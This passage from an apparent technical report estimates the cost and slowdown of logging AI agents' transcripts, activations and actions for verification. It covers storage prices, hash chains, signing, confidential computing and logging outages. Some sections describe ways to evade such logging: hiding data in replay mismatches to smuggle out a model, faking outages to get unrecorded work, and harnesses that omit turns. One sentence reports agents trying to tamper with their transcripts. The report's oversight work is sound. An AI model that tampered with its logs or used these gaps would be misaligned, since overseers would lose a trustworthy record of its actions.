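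For agents, the effect could be much greater. In the earlier example of a 100-turn session, the model received about 10 million tokens. If it wrote 500 tokens a turn, it received 200 input tokens, or 800 bytes, for every output token, which is four times as much as the JSON wrapping. This applies if the harness runs outside the data centre and the model's servers do not store the conversation between turns. Incremental logging would avoid most of this extra data.

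If the harness, tools and model all run inside the data centre, the agent's work may never cross the edge. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device catches the results of hidden work on the way out but does not directly prevent the work itself. They suggest also tapping the data centre's internal network, which carries the numbers that chips exchange as they compute.

Recording all of that internal traffic is impractical. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on the connections between servers would have to handle around 100 GB a second, and one on the links between individual chips around 1 TB a second. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 12,500 servers if each held eight. At 100 GB a second per server, they would produce 108,000 PB a day. Storing that would take almost 3.9 million 28 TB disks, which at €500 each would cost about €1.9 billion a day. Baker and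 colleagues conclude that the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passes.

### Activations and memory snapshots

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside each layer as it processes a token. Researchers study them to learn how a model reaches its answers, which may differ from the explanation in its written reasoning. For a Verifier, they are also evidence that the claimed model did the work, because a Prover trying to save compute by faking an output would have to fake the matching activations too.

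As an illustration, take a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 values of 2 bytes for every token:

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 MB per token

The activations for each token would take up 2 MB, 500,000 times the 4 bytes of the token's text. The reference deployment adds 1.5 million tokens a second, so its activations would come to 3 TB a second, or about 260 PB a day.

Published figures suggest this scale is reasonable. *Llama Scope* (2024), a study of a model with 8 billion parameters, gives 8 kB of activations per token for a single layer. The model has 32 layers, so keeping the activations from all of them would take about 260 kB per token. The trillion-parameter benchmark model in the OpenSFS slides has 128 layers of 25,872 values, or 6.6 MB per token, which is over three times the figure in the illustration. Recording more than one point in each layer would increase these totals.

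Some researchers have stored activations in bulk, but for far less text than a lab's agents produce. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that activations for 8 billion tokens, at every recorded point in two models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, take about 19 PB. The text would fit in 32 GB. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, reports about 110 PB of stored data. The reference deployment would produce that much in ten hours.

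A year of its activations would fill 3.4 million 28 TB disks. At €500 each, the disks would cost about €1.7 billion, or €340 million a year if they lasted five years. If accelerators processed 2,000 tokens a second each, 750 of them could handle the agents' new tokens. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, which puts the computing at about $13 million a year, so the storage would cost over 20 times as much. A frontier model may well need several times as many chips, but the storage would still cost more.

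*Gemma Scope* reaches the opposite conclusion for its own work, calculating that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. *Llama Scope* generated them as needed because its disks could not hold the data or deliver it fast enough. Storage makes sense for researchers who read the same activations many times, particularly if they need one layer at a time. Recomputing produces every layer in one pass, so it compares much better with storing all of them. A lab that expects to inspect one agent session in a thousand would do better to recompute the activations for that session.

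Snapshots of chip memory are another possible record. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to an AI chip that could save the contents of the chip's memory. A Verifier would then compare those contents with the workload the Prover declared. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one snapshot of 100,000 H100s takes 8 PB, and hourly snapshots take 192 PB a day. Like the taps, snapshots could only work on a sample.

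### What replaying a computation requires

Anyone with a model's weights and the exact text it processed can recompute its activations. Several factors can make the recomputed activations differ slightly from the originals, so the log has to record enough to control those factors.

Models normally choose each token partly at random. The program generates its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that produces the same sequence every time, so the log must include the seed for each request. Servers also process many requests together in a *batch*, and the other requests can affect the answer. For example, some models are divided into sub-networks called experts and may send a token to a different expert if the usual one is busy. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend replaying whole batches.

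Outputs can also differ because chips round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the version of the low-level programs (kernels) that run on it, and how the operator has split the model across chips. Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to log the kernel versions and how the model was split, along with the seeds and batches. They report that many fast systems already reproduce their results bit for bit when the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. DeepSeek has also released kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. The usual finding that models do not repeat their outputs exactly therefore comes from servers whose operators have not recorded or fixed these conditions.

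Without this information, a Verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a Prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 accelerators at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

The records are small if the lab stores them sensibly. For each turn, the log needs a seed, identifiers for the request and the server, the steps at which the request joined and left its batch, and hashes identifying the software version and settings. At an assumed 200 bytes per turn, the reference deployment's 750 turns a second produce 13 GB a day, or 2.5% of the transcript volume. Listing every request in the batch at every step, with 64 requests and 16-byte identifiers, would instead take 1,024 bytes for every 64 tokens the model writes, four times as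 much as the text.

Replay also requires data that the log references but does not contain. To check one agent's turn by replaying its batch, the Verifier's facility needs the inputs of every other request in the batch, some of which may have come from customers. It also needs the version of the model that produced the text. A lab that deploys 20 versions of a 2 TB model in a year can keep them all in 40 TB. During reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, the weights keep changing while the agents work. Replaying those sessions exactly would require the matching checkpoint for each one, which would again take petabytes of storage.

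Some agent tools use "replay" to mean reusing stored model responses rather than recomputing them. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that by default stores the messages sent to the model and the responses that came back, which its "mocked replay" then uses. This helps a developer find out why an agent's program crashed, but it cannot show a Verifier that the model really gave those responses. Even if the lab can recompute the model's responses, it still has to keep the tool outputs, because a web page, for example, may have changed since the agent read it.

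## What it costs to keep everything

Full retention is the simplest of the four designs. Until the retention period ends, an investigator can read exactly what an agent wrote and what its tools returned, and can ask questions nobody anticipated when the developer designed the log.

The amount on disk at any moment, the stock, follows from the daily volume:

stock = volume per day × days of retention × copies ÷ compression ratio

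The reference deployment produces 0.52 TB of plain text a day. If the lab keeps each day's logs for two years, the total grows to 378 TB and then levels off, because the lab deletes one day of old logs for each new day it adds. Keeping logs for six months would take 95 TB, and keeping them for ten years would take 1,900 TB. These figures are for one copy without compression. A second copy doubles them, and the 3 to 1 compression guessed at earlier would cut them to a third.

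Most of the logs a growing lab stores are recent. If the volume of new logs doubled every four months, the logs from the last six months would equal 3.7 months of output at the current rate, those from the last two years 5.7 months, and those from the last ten years 5.8 months. While that growth lasted, keeping logs for ten years instead of two would add less than 2% to the amount stored. The longer period would add substantially to the cost only once growth slowed.

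### Retention periods in existing law

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies that provide or use such systems must keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them, unless another law sets a different period. Providers must also keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting it on the market. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A lab's internal research agents would probably fall outside these rules, though the six-month minimum is still a useful benchmark.

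Rules elsewhere set longer retention periods for other kinds of records. US securities rules require brokers to keep many records for three or six years, either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail of every change. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers who publish redacted safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years. It sets no retention period for agent logs.

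European data-protection law, however, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification scheme could limit storage of sensitive data to perhaps a few days when the Verifier finds no discrepancies. That would be long enough for routine checks, but not for investigating an incident discovered months later.

### Drives and cloud storage in late 2026

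Drive prices rose steeply in 2026, mainly because AI data centres were buying so much storage. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that the retail price of an 8 TB hard drive rose from $200 to $400 within a year, and that of a 4 TB drive from $120 to $240, which brought them to $50 and $60 a terabyte. Bigger drives were much cheaper per terabyte at the start of the year, when a 24 TB model sold for $500, or $21 a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent*. That gap has since narrowed somewhat. Kannisto (2026), in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, says that enterprise drives of 22 TB and above now cost more than three times what they did a year earlier. He was explaining his own storage company's price rise, so he had a reason to stress the increase.

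Cankaya and colleagues price a 28 TB drive at €500, or about €18 a terabyte. Tripling that gives €54, so $60 a terabyte seems reasonable for a lab buying drives today without a long-term contract. Their €22.5 million estimate for a data centre's network traffic would also roughly triple.

Large buyers have been paying far less. Seagate, one of the three hard drive manufacturers, shipped 220 exabytes (220 million terabytes) in the quarter to 2 October 2026 on revenue of $4.23 billion, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. That averages about $19 a terabyte. Seagate has allocated most of its data-centre capacity through 2028 and is raising prices as contracts come up for renewal.

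Forecasts suggest that solid-state drives (SSDs) may get cheaper sooner than hard drives. SSDs, which store data on flash chips and are much faster than hard drives, have risen most in price. The contract price of a 512 GB model rose from $62.40 to $252 in a year, according to *SSD на 256 ГБ за год подорожал в 4 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. But the market-research firm TrendForce now expects flash prices to fall in 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *SNDK Stock Falls Overnight* reports. Kidwai (2026), in *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?*, thinks hard drives may stay expensive for longer. The head of the French cloud company OVHcloud hopes for normal prices in 2029, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (2026).

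A shortage could also leave a lab unable to buy drives at any price, but transcripts need too little storage for this to matter much. Two copies of the reference deployment's logs take up 378 TB a year, less than a millionth of what Seagate ships.

Cloud storage prices have moved less. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, still listed $0.023 per gigabyte per month for its standard storage tier in September 2026. The price drops to $0.022 after the first 50 TB and $0.021 above 500 TB, according to Toor, an executive at the storage vendor Cloudian. AWS's cheapest archive tier, Deep Archive, costs $0.00099. Competitors' archive tiers cost about two and a half times as much, at $0.0024 for Google and $0.0026 for Oracle in Finout's *Cloud storage pricing comparison*. Smaller providers have begun to raise prices. Storadera went from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte per month in August.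 NetApp, which sells storage systems to companies that run their own storage, raised list prices on its hard drive products by up to 40%, according to Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*.

The table gives the yearly cost of holding the reference deployment's logs once the total stored stops growing. The drives row covers two copies at $60 a terabyte, spread over a five-year life, and leaves out servers, power and space. The cloud rows count one copy because the provider's price includes protection against failed drives. The last row uses AWS's long-standing list prices for CloudWatch Logs, its log-analysis service, which are $0.50 per gigabyte taken in and $0.03 a month per gigabyte stored.

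| Where the logs are | Six months (95 TB) | Two years (378 TB) | Ten years (1,900 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Archive | $1,100 | $4,500 | $22,500 |
| Hard drives only | $2,300 | $9,100 | $45,000 |
| AWS standard storage | $26,000 | $100,000 | $483,000 |
| Log-analysis service | $129,000 | $231,000 | $776,000 |

Storadera's price has to cover servers, power and staff as well as drives, so it gives an idea of what a complete service costs. At €7.95, Storadera would charge about €36,000 a year for the two-year stock, which is four times the figure in the drives row and about a third of the price of AWS's standard tier.

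Cloud bills also include fees that depend on how the lab uses the storage. *Rising fees could undermine cloud budgets* (2026), by the security distributor Loophold, cites a survey in which fees made up half of what customers paid for cloud storage. The survey is by the storage provider Wasabi, which competes with the large clouds and has an interest in the result, but an agent log could easily run up such fees.

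The reference deployment makes 750 turns a second, or 24 billion a year. If the harness uploaded each turn as a separate file, the uploads would cost $118,000 a year at AWS's rate of $0.005 per thousand. That is more than the cost of storing two years of logs in the standard tier. Uploading in batches of 100 MB would cut the fee to about $10. Small files are also expensive to archive. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, AWS bills for an extra 40 kB of metadata per archived file, 8 kB of it at the standard rate. An 8 kB turn archived as its own file therefore costs about 28 times as much to store as its data alone would.

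Restoring 10 TB from Deep Archive costs $200 and takes 12 hours, according to *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026). At that rate, restoring all six months of logs would cost about $1,900, more than storing them for a year. AWS also charges its standard storage rate for the temporary restored copy, about $2,100 a month for this volume. Deep Archive bills each file for at least 180 days, so a lab that deleted its logs after 30 days would still pay for six months.

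### Why log-analysis services cost more

Loading one gigabyte into the log-analysis service costs as much as storing it in AWS's standard tier for 22 months, or in Deep Archive for 42 years. The customer is paying mostly for search. Ordinary cloud storage lets a user retrieve a file by name, but to find which sessions mentioned a particular dataset, a program has to read every file.

A log-analysis service does much of this work as the data arrives. It splits each entry into fields, such as the time, agent and tool, and many services also build an index, a list of the terms in the logs and where each one occurs. An index can take up as much space as the text. The service stores recent data and indexes on fast storage, and keeps servers running to answer searches within seconds. Fast storage is expensive at the moment. A 30 TB enterprise SSD costs $22,600, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft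 365 slashes storage capacity for shared accounts amid industry-wide shortages*. That is about $750 a terabyte, more than 12 times the hard drive price used here.

The table greatly overstates the service's long-term cost because CloudWatch charges for storage by compressed size. If the logs compressed 3 to 1, the two-year total would fall to about $140,000 and the ten-year total to about $322,000, less than half the figure in the table. The charge for taking in data, $95,000 a year for the reference deployment, stays the same however long the lab keeps its logs. Other vendors charge for each entry and each day it stays searchable, which can make long retention much more expensive.

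One cheaper way to keep everything searchable is to send only the labels of each turn (the time, agent, tool and file names) to the log-analysis service and keep the text in ordinary cloud storage. At 1,000 bytes a turn, the labels would be about an eighth of the volume, and ingesting them would cost $12,000 a year. For the rare question that needs the full text, the lab can scan all of it. A hundred machines that each read 1 GB a second would get through six months of logs in 16 minutes. At $5 a terabyte, a common price for such scans, the search would cost about $470.

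These prices partly explain why people disagree about whether full logging is affordable. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank whose agents check new clients would find it impractically expensive to retain and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They recommend logging in less detail and concentrating on risky deployments. They give no storage figures, and their objection combines the cost of storage with the much larger cost of examining the data. They also note that a bank's logs are spread across several companies that don't share them. This is less of a problem for a frontier lab running its own models on its own platform, and the price of storage is a weak reason for such a lab to leave reasoning out of its logs.

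### Testing the 0.01% estimate

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds on the order of 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Their calculation compares the cost of storing one byte with the cost of processing it:

- A 2 TB SSD costs $90, or $4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per byte.
- The Prover keeps the byte for one month, and the drive lasts a year, so the storage costs a twelfth of that, $3.75 × 10⁻¹².
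- A model with 70 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion operations.
- An H100 chip can do up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one token takes 71 microseconds. At $2 an hour, that costs $3.9 × 10⁻⁸.
- At 2 bytes a token, processing costs $1.96 × 10⁻⁸ per byte.

Dividing the first cost by the second gives 0.019%. Some of the assumptions make this figure too low. For example, the $90 SSD is now hard to find, since Shanklin reports prices near or above $400 for 2 TB. Other assumptions make it too high, such as a drive that lasts only one year and a chip that always runs at full speed.

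The next table changes the assumptions one at a time to suit agent logs. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Effect on the ratio | Storage as a share of inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 0.019% |
| 2 TB SSD costs $400 | × 4.4 | 0.085% |
| Plain text at 4 bytes a token | × 2 | 0.17% |
| Three copies | × 3 | 0.51% |
| Index as large as the text | × 2 | 1.0% |
| Six months of retention | × 6 | 6.1% |
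| Chip processes 2,000 tokens a second | ÷ 7.1 | 0.86% |
| Hard drives at $60 a terabyte | ÷ 3.3 | 0.26% |
| Drives last five years | ÷ 5 | 0.052% |

The highest share in the table, about 6%, applies only if a lab keeps six months of logs on SSDs that it throws away after a year. With more sensible storage and the realistic chip speed from the network traffic estimate, the share falls to about 0.05%, which is more than double the original figure but still tiny.

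The table leaves out two features of agent sessions that affect the processing cost. Much of a transcript consists of tool outputs, which the model reads but doesn't write. Reading a token normally takes less chip time than writing one, which raises the ratio. Agents also re-read their whole context at every turn, which lowers it. If no work were saved between turns, the model would process about 50 tokens for every token logged in the 100-turn session described earlier. Frontier models may also be much larger than 70 billion parameters, which would lower the ratio further.

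The reference deployment's computing bill is about $13 million a year. Keeping two years of logs would add 0.8% to that bill in AWS's standard tier, 1.1% to 1.8% in the log-analysis service, depending on compression, and 0.03% in Deep Archive. With ten times as many agents, each writing ten times as fast, storage and computing would both cost about 100 times as much, so these percentages would hardly change.

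The estimate only applies to data that a model has processed. If a tool produces a 1 GB file and the model reads 100 kB of it, the lab stores 10,000 times as much data as the model processed. The estimate doesn't apply to checkpoints at all. Saving a 15 TB checkpoint every hour for a year takes up 131 PB. A single copy on hard drives would cost about $7.9 million, and the standard tier would cost about $33 million a year. Keeping all text is cheap, but an agreement that required keeping every record in a data centre would cost far more.

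### Security, deletion and staff

Encrypting the logs takes almost no computing power, since an ordinary server can encrypt data much faster than the 6 MB a second that the reference deployment produces. Looking after the keys is harder. Anyone who obtains a key can read the logs, and the logs become unreadable if the lab loses it, so the lab has to protect its keys for as long as it keeps the logs. That may be ten years, during which the staff who created the keys leave and the software around them changes. Many organisations use hardware security modules, which are devices that store keys and prevent anyone from copying them out. Cloud providers rent these for around $1.50 an hour, so a pair costs about $26,000 a year, about the same as storing six months of logs in the standard tier.

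Write-once storage stops the operator, and even the account's owner, from changing or deleting a log before a set date. Major cloud providers offer it as a setting on ordinary storage. Mistakes also stay until that date, so if an agent prints a customer's medical record or a password into its transcript, the lab cannot simply remove it.

Keeping everything can conflict with the lab's duty to delete personal data. The lab could encrypt each session with a separate 32-byte key and destroy the key when the law requires deletion. The encrypted file would stay in place, but nobody could read it. However, a Prover could destroy evidence the same way, so the Verifier would need some control over deletion, for example by holding part of every key or approving each deletion. Baker and colleagues also suggest that large customers could store their own data and hand it over on request, small customers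 could be exempt, and the Prover could keep the data encrypted in the owner's country. Each option removes some records from the lab's direct control, and the exemption leaves gaps in the log.

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The duty to keep new logs lasted more than four months, until late September 2025.

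OpenAI's public statements about the order were mostly about privacy. It said the demand conflicted with its promises to users, and that it was keeping the data in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order did not affect enterprise and education customers, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from keeping their data, so the company had to treat some customers' logs differently from others. When the publishers wanted to search the logs, OpenAI told the court that extracting 20 million conversations and removing identifying details would take about three months. At an assumed 25 kB each, those conversations would total 500 GB, about as much as the reference deployment produces in a day.

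Agents inside a lab produce fewer records about members of the public, but the lab would need a similar system to protect its research, with separate storage, restricted access and a record of who opened what. Someone also has to check that backups work, handle requests to delete or hold data, and move everything to new hardware every few years. If this takes three engineers at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, the staff cost $1.2 million a year. That is 12 times the cost of keeping two years of logs in the standard tier and about 9% of the $13 million computing bill. Unlike the storage bill, the staff cost would grow slowly if the lab ran ten times as many agents.

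## How much recording slows the agents down

Besides requiring storage and staff, logging can slow agents down, because an agent may have to wait while the system records what the agent is about to do.

### One event on its way to the disk

Suppose a model asks for the last thousand lines of a training job's output file. Before running the command, the harness *emits* an event, a small record of the command, the time and the session. It *copies* the event to a logging server, which holds it in a *buffer* in memory. The server *hashes* the event with the previous event's hash, forming a chain in which changing one entry changes every later hash. It then *signs* the new hash with a private key, *writes* the event to disk and sends back an *acknowledgement*.

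The times in this table are round figures for ordinary servers in one data centre, not measurements.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Emit | 0.02 ms |
| Copy to the logging server | 0.25 ms |
| Buffer | none if the agent is waiting, otherwise up to a second or more |
| Hash 8 kB | 0.02 ms |
| Sign | 0.05 ms |
| Write to solid-state drives | 1 ms |
| Acknowledge | 0.25 ms |

The path takes about 1.6 ms in total. Waiting for it once in each 40-second turn of the reference deployment adds 0.004%. Cankaya and colleagues put the time a model needs to write one token at about 30 ms, nearly 20 times as long as the wait. The wait would noticeably slow only very quick tools, such as one that reads a small file in 5 ms. Even if the lab also waited for a second site with a round trip of 50 ms, the total delay would be about 0.13% of the turn.

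How useful the log is as evidence depends largely on the copying step. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. A chain protects only the entries it contains, so if the harness never sends an event, every hash and signature still checks out. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges this limit and lists completeness as a non-goal.

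One way to keep a copy of the log on another machine is to route the agent's actions through that machine. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a separate machine approves or denies each tool call and adds a numbered, hash-chained row to its log for every decision, so an agent can't use a guarded tool without leaving a row.

### Waiting for the log, or recording in the background

With *synchronous* logging, the agent waits for the acknowledgement before it acts, whereas with *asynchronous* logging the harness hands over the event and runs the command immediately.

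A synchronous design needs only one wait per turn. The model's writing changes nothing outside the conversation, so the harness can log it in the background. The harness then holds the next tool call until the server has acknowledged everything up to and including that call. Databases use the same technique, called write-ahead logging. Waiting after every token would be much slower, adding 1.6 ms to each 30 ms token, a delay of about 5%.

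Asynchronous logging removes even the single wait, but a crash destroys whatever is still in the buffer. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logging system in which each processor core passes its events on every 200 ms and a second buffer empties once a second, so a crash can lose about 1.2 seconds of events. That is 24 kB, or about three turns, on a machine that runs 100 of the reference deployment's agents, and 7.2 MB, or 900 turns, on a single server that logs for all 30,000.

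A larger buffer helps logging continue when the disk is slow, but a crash can lose more data. At 6 MB a second, the reference deployment would fill a 1 GB buffer in less than three minutes, and a crash at that point would lose all of it.

The missing events are the last ones before the crash, which an investigator will want most if an agent caused the crash. An intruder who takes over the machine can also alter events that are still waiting in the queue. Nitro tags each event with a secret key immediately and writes the event to disk later. It replaces the key after every entry, so an intruder who arrives afterwards can destroy earlier entries but cannot rewrite them unnoticed.

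### Measurements of tracing

Measurements on real agents suggest that recording takes little time or computing power, though some of the measurements are weak. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, recorded eight agent applications, including coding, web research and customer service agents. Their software wraps the shared library that an application uses to call the model and records when each model call and tool call starts and ends. Tasks took 0.1% longer with this recording, and the program that collected the records used less than 5% of one processor core.

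Recording inside the application misses whatever happens outside it. If an agent runs a script that starts other programs, the application sees only one command. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, recorded at the level of the operating system instead. Their tool reads the agent's messages to and from the model and also notes which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. They timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with the recorder and three times without:

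| Task | Without recording | With recording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a code repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, but three runs are too few to trust a difference this small. When Wang and colleagues ran a different coding agent twice on the same requests with the same random seed, the number of model calls per request differed by about 13 on average, or 76% of the usual total. Some of the 3.4% and 4.9% slowdowns may come from the agent taking more steps, not from the recording. Compiling code varies less from run to run, and it showed almost no slowdown.

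Under heavier load, operating-system logging can take up a lot of processor time and lose most of the log data. Zhao and colleagues compared several loggers on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores, running each test 30 times. The stress tests included a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel, both of which generate events very quickly. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, added 16% to 895% to the processor time of the programs it recorded. It lost 31% to 98% of the log data in the stress tests, while Nitro lost 0% to 2.2%.

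The difference came mostly from engineering. When Zhao and colleagues added tamper protection to a fast existing logger without redesigning it, its overhead rose nearly sixfold and its data loss about 35-fold. Nitro lets each processor core tag its own events, so the cores don't have to wait for a shared key. It also shrinks the log entries, which averaged 24 bytes in the mail server test, compared with 850 for Linux's standard logger. Agents that compile and test code all day will produce bursts of this kind, so a lab should measure lost events as well as slowdown.

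Some monitoring products keep overhead down by recording less. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, warns that its agent traces are not a complete record and that it may truncate long messages and tool results. Some of its settings leave out the content unless the customer asks for it. A lab can't assume that recording full transcripts would add only as much overhead as such a product does.

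### Hashing and signing

The reference deployment has to hash 6 MB of text a second. One ordinary processor core can hash around 500 MB a second, so this takes about 1% of a core. Even the largest case considered earlier, 300,000 agents at 500 tokens a second each, would need only slightly more than one core.

Handling many small events takes more work than hashing their text. If a turn produces three events (the model's text, the tool call and the tool's output), the reference deployment produces 2,250 events a second. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a test of a hash-chained recorder written in Python, which took 22.4 microseconds to record each event, compared with 0.24 to add it to an unprotected list in memory. The recorder is 93 times slower, but it can still handle about 44,600 events a second on one core, and the reference deployment would use 5% of that. The test's timings are the best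 of several repeats, so speeds in normal use are probably somewhat lower.

Signing log entries used to be the bottleneck. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) arranged the hashes in a tree, so that a checker can confirm one event without reading the whole log. They measured just over 1,750 events a second on a desktop processor of the time, with signatures taking up 83% of the work. They estimated that signing only one entry in 16 would have raised the rate to about 17,000 events a second. Signing less often is safe because each signature also covers the entries before it.

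Processors and signature methods have improved since then. Ed25519, a common modern method, takes about 0.05 ms or less per signature. The next table shows what the reference deployment would need for different signing intervals, and how much space a year of signatures would take with Ed25519 and with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Each signature takes 64 bytes with Ed25519 and 2,420 bytes with this version of ML-DSA.

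| One signature for | Signatures a second | Share of one core | Ed25519, per year | ML-DSA, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each event | 2,250 | 11% | 4.5 TB | 172 TB |
| Each turn | 750 | 4% | 1.5 TB | 57 TB |
| Each agent, every minute | 500 | 2.5% | 1 TB | 38 TB |
| Each session of 100 turns | 7.5 | 0.04% | 15 GB | 0.6 TB |
| All agents together, every minute | 0.02 | almost none | 34 MB | 1.3 GB |

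The share of a core in each row is for Ed25519. Signing is fast enough in every row, but the signatures could take up too much space. Signing every event with ML-DSA would nearly double the size of the log, which takes in 190 TB of text a year. Signing each agent's log every minute saves little compared with signing every turn, because a turn already lasts 40 seconds. Covering many agents, or a whole session, with one signature saves much more. *NovaFabric* signs each session as a single package with a trusted timestamp. In the reference deployment, a session of 100 turns lasts 67 minutes, so with one signature per session, whoever controls the logging server could alter the early entries for more than an hour before they were signed.

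If the lab keeps its signing key in a hardware security module, the module's speed limits how often the lab can sign its logs. Assuming each module can make 1,000 signatures a second, signing every event would take three modules, while signing once a minute for all agents would leave one almost idle.

A programmable chip can hash data far faster than agents can write it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one circuit running SHA-3, a standard hash function, handles about 34 gigabits a second. Twelve circuits together would handle about 410 gigabits a second and use roughly 13% of a chip that costs about $4,000. Their worst case for a data centre of 100,000 accelerators is 40 GB a second, or 320 gigabits. If the device hashed every 200-byte message separately, it would need 13 circuits, which would still fit easily on the chip. The extra circuit is needed because SHA-3 works in blocks of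 136 bytes, so each message would take up two blocks.

These figures are estimates from published circuit speeds, not tests of a finished device. A Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 megabits a second, less than the 48 megabits of text the reference deployment produces each second.

Their device would delay traffic because it holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can hide a message in the timing. Cankaya and colleagues put this delay at 10 to 100 ms. If an agent's harness runs outside the data centre, each turn's request and reply both cross the device, which adds 20 to 200 ms, or 0.05% to 0.5% of a 40-second turn.

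### When the logging server fails

A lab has to decide in advance whether agents stop or continue when the logging server doesn't acknowledge a record. If they stop, research halts whenever the server is down, but if they continue, the log will have gaps.

If one server logged for all 30,000 agents, failed once a month and took 30 minutes to restore, it would be down for six hours a year, or 0.07% of the time. Stopping the agents during these outages would lose 180,000 agent-hours a year, about 17 times as much as waiting 1.6 ms on every turn. Letting them continue would leave 16 million turns, or 130 GB of text, unrecorded each year.

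Stopping the agents can also delay them after the server returns. The machines that run the model keep the results of processing each conversation in memory, so the model doesn't have to re-read everything at each turn, but they discard these results when they need the space. For one coding agent, Wang and colleagues found that the share of text the machines could reuse fell from 91% to below 4% as load rose. If the results were lost for all 30,000 agents, and their contexts averaged 100,000 tokens, the machines would have to re-read 3 billion tokens. At an assumed 10,000 tokens a second for each of 750 chips, that would take nearly seven minutes.

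With a second server, the agents would lose only about 15 seconds a year if the two servers failed independently. But servers that run the same software tend to fail together. If one failure in ten came from a shared cause, such as a faulty update, the agents would lose 36 minutes a year.

The lab could also let agents continue for a limited time while their own machines store the log and send it on when the server recovers. Half an hour of text from 100 agents is only 36 MB. But the agents might be able to access those files, and in the Hugging Face incident agents tried to tamper with their transcripts. A stricter rule would let agents read files during an outage but block them from changing code, starting jobs or using the internet.

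Gaps in the log are a problem for a Verifier even when they all have innocent explanations. Cankaya and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem, in which a Prover pretends that a chip has failed and uses the point where a reply breaks off as a signal. They estimate that this could leak about 13 bits per failure, and suggest screening for suspicious failure rates. A gap in the agents' log could hide far more, since a single 30-minute outage in the example covers 1.35 million turns.

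Screening would catch only a careless Prover. If the server fails at random 12 times a year on average, chance alone produces 18 or more failures in about one year out of 16. A Prover who faked six extra outages would look unlucky, and would gain three hours of unrecorded work by 30,000 agents. Requiring agents to stop during outages removes that gain, provided the Verifier can confirm that they stopped, for example from the chips' power readings.

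## How much confidential-computing modes slow AI work

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains, so a Prover could run a modified harness that leaves some turns out of an otherwise valid log. Confidential-computing (CC) mode can help because the hardware attests which software it loaded.

### Tying a record to known software

Suppose the Prover and the Verifier have both inspected the code of a harness and its logging program. The Prover starts them in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hardware's owner can't read or change it. The processor hashes the software as it loads. The logging program then creates a signing key inside the encrypted memory, and the processor signs an attestation containing the software's hash and the public half of the key. The Verifier checks that the hash matches the code it inspected. Any log entry with a valid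 signature from that key must then have come from that program, unless someone has broken the hardware's protection.

The accelerator needs an attestation too, or the operator could interfere with the model's computation on it. According to NVIDIA, the accelerator measures its firmware as it boots, opens a secure session with the driver in the confidential virtual machine, and signs a report that the user can check before sending any work.

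An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of bugs. The Verifier also has to trust the chipmaker. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that existing applications run unchanged in NVIDIA's CC mode, but that the system behind it is proprietary, complex and hard to inspect. That could be a serious obstacle in an agreement between the United States and China. The design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids this problem by hashing traffic at the edge of the data centre and replaying a selection of the work, so CC mode is not the only way to make a log verifiable.

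### The encrypted boundaries

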